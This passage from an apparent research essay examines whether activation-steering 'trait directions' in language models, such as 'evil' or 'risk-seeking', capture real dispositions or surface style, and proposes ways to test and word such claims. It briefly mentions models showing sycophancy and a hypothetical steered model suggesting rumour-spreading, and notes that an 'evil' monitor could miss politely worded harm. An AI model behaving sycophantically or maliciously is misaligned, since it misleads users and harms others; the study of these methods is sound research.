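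Linear projection also fails to remove some surface features. Suppose that harsh threats and harsh jokes shift the activations in opposite directions. In a shortcut contrast with equal numbers of each, the shifts would cancel, so subtracting the resulting direction would remove neither. But if the replies on the evil side of the trait contrast contain many threats and few jokes, the trait direction will still include the shift caused by threats. Building several shortcut directions from different kinds of text would help in this case, but not if a feature depends on more complicated combinations.

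Steering with the remaining direction may still change the output's style even if the removal worked. Models are trained on many stories in which villains speak menacingly, so a model's later layers may turn a direction that encodes only malice into menacing prose. To find out whether the remaining effect is a disposition, researchers still need a task whose results don't depend on tone.

The result is just as ambiguous when little of the effect remains and the trait consists partly of style, as warmth and humour do. Extraversion partly fits this description, since its judged score in Nagao and colleagues' conversations depended on both the trait instruction and the style instruction. For such traits, researchers can report the effect with and without the stylistic part, but they cannot determine from the experiment which version should count as the trait.

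## What a trait name may claim

People usually read more into a trait direction's name than its tests support. A developer who sees that a model's "evil" score has risen will probably assume that the model has become more willing to do harm, even if researchers had tested the direction only on tone. Philosophers call this kind of mistake reification, which means treating an abstraction as a thing. Here, the mistake is to treat the label researchers gave a direction as the discovery of a trait inside the model.

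### From a word to a trait

Reification is easy to miss because the process that leads to it looks like ordinary research. To map 240 traits, Lu and colleagues started from a list of words, including "acerbic". For each word, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The researchers choose the word.
2. A language model writes contrasting prompts from it.
3. The standard recipe turns the prompts into a vector.
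4. The researchers label the vector "acerbic".
5. A reader concludes that the vector is the model's acerbity.

Choosing a word, writing prompts and subtracting averages are procedures, so they can't be true or false. Labelling the vector makes no claim about the model's character if the label only records which prompts the vector came from. The first such claim is the reader's conclusion, and none of these steps is evidence for it.

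The procedure also produces directions for words that don't name a trait. Geng and colleagues took their 385 trait scales from a quiz in which fans rate fictional characters, and one of the scales runs from Coke to Pepsi. It passed every filter, so the judge must have scored at least ten answers as strongly Coke and at least ten as strongly Pepsi, and the procedure produced a Coke–Pepsi direction in Qwen2.5-7B. A comparison with human ratings, which come from outside the procedure, showed that this direction was nearly meaningless. Its relations to other traits matched the ratings far worse than those of most scales.

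Even when a trait word is meaningful, calling a vector "the evil direction" overstates how unique and stable it is. Very different vectors can produce the same trait score, and the direction for a trait can change with the persona the model adopts.

### Independent traits or independent lists

Geometry may not show which directions are real traits. The directions for five traits could be at right angles even if the model does not have five separate traits. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 comparison, tested three lists of traits on three families of models. Two were established frameworks, OCEAN (the Big Five) and MBTI (the Myers–Briggs scheme that sorts people into 16 types), and the third was an ad hoc collection.

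The comparison used effective rank, which measures how many independent dimensions a set of vectors fills. The usual definition is

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of trait vectors, which measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. As a percentage of the number of traits, it is 100 when all the vectors are at right angles and have equal length. OCEAN and MBTI scored 97 to 99 per cent, and the ad hoc collection scored 85 per cent.

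These percentages may make the vectors look more independent than they are. By the formula above, five vectors of equal length would score about 97 per cent if every pair had a cosine of 0.3, and about 88 per cent if every pair had a cosine of 0.6.

The study concludes that independence comes mainly from the framework's design, not from the model. This is plausible because psychologists built the Big Five by looking for groups of trait words that go together in descriptions of people, and tried to keep the overlap between groups small. Prompts for conscientiousness will therefore mention being organised and punctual, while prompts for extraversion will mention being talkative. The two contrasts share little vocabulary, so their vectors could be nearly at right angles even if they captured only vocabulary. A list that includes both "evil" and "impolite" does not limit overlap in this way.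 Geng and colleagues' scales are an extreme case of overlap, as just two axes account for 59 per cent of the variance among their 385 directions.

The result for MBTI supports this explanation. Many psychologists reject its division of people into types, yet its vectors are about as independent as those for the Big Five. Independence therefore can't show which framework describes personality better, let alone whether a model has a personality. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts directions for the cognitive functions in Jung's theory, on which MBTI is based. Because earlier studies disagree about independence, it also extracts directions for combinations of functions directly and measures how much of them the separate directions explain.

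The disagreement extends even to the Big Five. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) found that personality traits share a low-dimensional space. A follow-up on two models of about 8 billion parameters, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), found substantial overlap between the Big Five directions. The follow-up extracted these directions from texts labelled high or low on each trait, and the traits may be correlated in those texts as they are in the people who wrote them.

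Steering a model on one trait also had large side effects on other traits. The researchers compared steering towards a trait with steering away from it, using a judge's ratings from 1 to 5. When they steered the Llama model on openness, its openness rating differed by 3.1 points between the two conditions, but its neuroticism rating differed by 3.5 in the opposite direction. In eight of the ten combinations of model and trait, the largest side effect was at least as big as the intended effect.

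Making the five directions exactly orthogonal changed little. Averaged over the ten combinations, the largest side effect fell only from 2.85 to 2.55 points, while the intended effect stayed at 2.74. In the framework comparison, removing the overlap between vectors likewise had a negligible effect on behaviour. So even when the directions are orthogonal, the traits may not be separate in what the model writes.

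Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the traits are coupled inside the model, and that steering moves it along a broader social axis. The judge may also contribute to the apparent coupling, since a cheerful reply can seem open, agreeable and emotionally stable at once. Under either explanation, "openness" is too specific a name for the Llama direction.

### The functional reply

A defender of trait directions could answer that this standard is too strict, since nobody has found a thing called honesty inside a person either. We call people honest because they reliably tell the truth, and on a functional view that is all "honest" means.

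Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, give a precise version of this view. They start with a set of inputs and a measure $m$ that turns the model's responses into a score, such as the percentage of questions it answers truthfully. A trait is a particular score $s$. The model has the trait consistently to the extent that the mean squared deviation from $s$ is small:

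$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m - s)^2\big] = (\mu - s)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average score. A model that takes a huge risk in half of its trials and no risk in the rest can have the same average as one that always takes a moderate risk, but only the second is consistently moderate.

Under this definition, a trait is a pattern in what the model does rather than a thing inside it, and the vector is at most one of its causes. A claim about a trait also has to include the conditions under which it holds, because a model that is truthful on one set of questions might not be on another.

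However, the functional view doesn't settle whether a direction captures character or style, because talking like a stage villain is also a reliable pattern of behaviour. If $m$ is a judge's score that rises with a menacing tone, a model that talks this way will have the trait that $m$ measures, but calling that trait "evil" will mislead people. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the chosen measure.

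A model can't pass their test of intention through tone alone. A model intends an outcome if it changes its response once the outcome is guaranteed anyway. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model advises calling an ambulance. If the user says an ambulance is already coming, a model that was trying to get help there should give other advice, such as taking aspirin.

The same test could be applied to a malice direction. Suppose a steered model suggests spreading rumours to force a colleague out of a job, and is then told that the colleague has already resigned. A model pursuing that outcome would have no reason to keep suggesting the rumours, while one that only talks like a villain might continue. A model that aims at cruelty for its own sake might also continue, so the test detects particular aims better than general malice. The model must also reason well enough to recognise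 that circumstances have changed. In Ward and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions, the smallest models scored lowest for helpful and harmless intentions.

They also distinguish stationary traits, which stay the same throughout a conversation, from reflective traits, which mirror the model's earlier behaviour in it. A steered model that has written three menacing replies may continue in that style simply because those replies are in its context, so persistence within one conversation is weak evidence of a disposition.

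### Useful without being a trait

Another reply is that a direction can be useful whatever it captures. In one training method, developers add an undesirable direction, such as "evil", to the model's activations while they fine-tune it. *Persona vectors*, a post on the standard extraction method, compares this to a vaccine. The direction supplies the change that harmful training data would otherwise cause, so the model learns less of that change and behaves better once the direction is removed. This requires only that the direction overlap with what training would have changed, so it could work just as well if half of the direction were tone.

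The name matters more in monitoring, because an operator who knows a direction as "evil" might not expect it to miss politely worded harm, as they would if it were called "menacing tone".

### Traits and situations in people

Psychologists have long argued over how far trait names apply to people. In 1968, Walter Mischel noted that personality measures rarely correlated with specific behaviour above about 0.30, and argued that situations matter more than trait theories allowed. Defenders of traits have several answers, and each applies differently to trait directions.

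The first answer was that single acts are poor evidence. If any two acts correlate at only 0.1, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the averages of two sets of 20 acts will correlate at 0.69. A broad tendency can therefore be real even if it barely shows in one card game. Giving 20 different tasks to a model is also much easier than giving them to a person.

Mischel later argued, with Yuichi Shoda, that the stable part of someone's personality is often their pattern of responses to different situations. A child may hit back when other children tease them but submit when an adult scolds them. This suggests giving directions narrower names. "Turns over more cards in this game" is less impressive than "risk-seeking", but it describes a reliable effect. Other psychologists treat a trait as a distribution of momentary states, so an extravert is someone who behaves sociably more often than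 most people.

These answers all assume that some pattern recurs when the same person returns to the same situation. In their study of intentions, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether models' behaviour recurs in this way across separate conversations. Implicit bias recurred almost perfectly and honesty partly, but sycophantic behaviour did not recur at all. On the functional view, then, there is good reason to call implicit bias a trait of these models, but not sycophancy as that task measured it. A direction named "sycophantic" could still change the behaviour, but describing it as the model's own level of sycophancy would be misleading.

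### Do human constructs fit language models?

Even if traits are real in people, their names may not fit models. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call this the problem of construct equivalence. They compare it to a familiar error in cross-cultural psychology, where researchers use a test from one culture in another without checking that the concept exists there.

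Ye and colleagues' review cites several studies in which constructs developed for humans fitted models poorly. Sühr and colleagues found that models' answers did not separate cleanly into the Big Five, and that models often agreed with both a statement and its reverse. Peereboom and colleagues found that a test based on HEXACO, a six-factor alternative to the Big Five, did not apply to models because key factors may be missing. Some researchers have instead derived new constructs from models' responses, but different methods have produced different sets. Ye and colleagues use "construct" only for systematic patterns in a model's responses, and make no claim about a psychological state behind them.

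Geng and colleagues' results are compatible with the findings above, although they seem to point the other way. The two main axes of their trait directions correspond to intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists in the 1960s found in people's impressions of personality. Geng and colleagues infer that this structure is latent in language, so a model can learn it from the way people describe one another. Their evidence supports the claim that a direction represents a concept such as cruelty, at least in the one model they studied, but they did not test whether the model uses the structure when it acts.

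### The rival-label test

Researchers can test a trait name by comparing it with a stylistic one. They would find the stylistic feature that correlates most strongly with the direction, name the direction after it, and check which of the two names better predicts what happens in new cases. This test is a proposal, but it needs only the methods already described.

The names have to lead to different predictions in the new cases. For a direction called "risk-seeking", an obvious rival name is "prefers large numbers", because removing quantity cues greatly weakened the behavioural effect of directions built from task instructions. The table shows some possible tasks.

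| New case | Prediction from "risk-seeking" | Prediction from "prefers large numbers" |
|---|---|---|
| How many cards to turn over | More | More |
| How many months of expenses to keep in savings | Fewer | More |
| How many chairs to put out for a meeting of known size | No change | More |
| Whether to take an unmarked mountain path at dusk | Yes, more often | No change |

The card game can't distinguish the two names, however many times the model plays it. Researchers should write down each name's predictions for the other cases before steering the model, then count how many of each name's predictions are correct. If neither name predicts well, the direction needs a third name.

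The test also works for projection scores. Pairing each of 20 harmful but courteous replies with each of 20 harmless but menacing ones gives 400 pairs. If "evil" is a good name for the direction, the harmful reply should score higher in most pairs. If the harmless reply scores higher in 340 of them, "menacing tone" is the better name.

Geng and colleagues projected quoted dialogue from 256 fictional characters onto the trait directions and compared the results with human ratings of the characters. None of these characters had been used to extract the directions. The median correlation was 0.33 across all 385 scales and 0.40 on the 195 scales that best matched human judgement. The dialogue contained almost no explicit trait words, so the directions had captured more than vocabulary.

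On the better scales, about 7 per cent of characters had a negative correlation, and Geng and colleagues traced these failures to characters whose speech doesn't match their personality. Little John's blunt lines made him look cold and self-interested, though people rate him as a warm companion. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined. In these cases the directions matched the speech rather than the personality, and Geng and colleagues call what they measure a character's "surface persona".

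These cases favour a name such as "sounds warm" over "is warm". But they don't compare the two names fairly, because dialogue contains few of a character's actions and the researchers explained the failures only after finding them. For a stronger test, researchers could ask people who don't know the characters to rate their lines, choose characters for whom these ratings differ from the usual ones, and add passages that describe what the characters do.

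A trait name may describe a direction better than one alternative but worse than another. In Sun and Zhang's games, for example, vectors for the model's own behaviour were partly distinct from vectors for its expectations of others. A direction called "altruistic" should therefore also be tested against "expects others to be generous", an alternative that has nothing to do with style.

### Wording a result

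The trait name in a paper's title matters less if the results are stated precisely. The table shows how to word each of the four claims about a "risk-seeking" direction, assuming the evidence supports that claim.

| Claim | Suitable wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| It separates the two groups | "The direction separates new replies written under risk-seeking and cautious instructions." | "We located risk-seeking in the model." |
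| It changes what the model says | "Steering makes the model describe itself more as a risk-taker would." | "Steering makes the model risk-seeking." |
| It changes what the model chooses | "Steering makes the model turn over more cards in the Columbia Card Task than random directions do." | "The direction controls the model's appetite for risk." |
| It corresponds to a stable disposition | "Steering increased risk-taking in 17 of 20 dissimilar tasks, under five personas and in both plain and excited language." | "This is the model's disposition towards risk." |

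The figures in the last row are invented, and no published risk direction has passed such a test. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study of risk-taking, directions built from trait descriptions supported the second wording. Directions built from the models' own choices supported the third, but hardly changed the models' self-descriptions. Evidence for a claim lower in the table therefore doesn't establish the ones above it, and researchers need to report each separately. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026), a study of how gains and losses affect risk-taking, for example, tests separately whether prompts change the model's choices, whether a linear probe can read the relevant information from its activations, and whether steering can control the choices.

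*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for a broader name. Its vectors, derived from the model's own risk behaviour, influenced risky decisions, judgements of risk and text about risk, and gave more control than vectors derived from contrasting prompts. It would be fair to say that the vectors changed decisions, judgements and writing about risk, which is a wider effect than a change in one card game. However, all three outcomes concern risk and could share the same vocabulary.

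It may be better to use separate trait names for what a model says about itself and how it acts. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions that changed self-report were nearly at right angles to those that changed behaviour. When they combined one of each to push the same way, the model's self-report and choices moved together in 91 per cent of cases. When they reversed the self-report part, the two moved in opposite directions in 77 per cent. A single "risk-seeking" label would hide the difference between the two parts.

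Negative results need the same care. If steering changes the number of cards no more than random directions do, this shows only that any effect was too small to detect at that strength, on that task and in that model. Concluding that the direction captures only style would require separate evidence, such as a rival-label test that favors the stylistic name.

Kocielnik and colleagues avoid some of these problems by naming most of their extraction methods after the source of the contrast, as in "Choice-Contrast" for a direction built from the model's own choices. Such a name is less memorable than "risk-seeking", but it stays accurate regardless of later test results.
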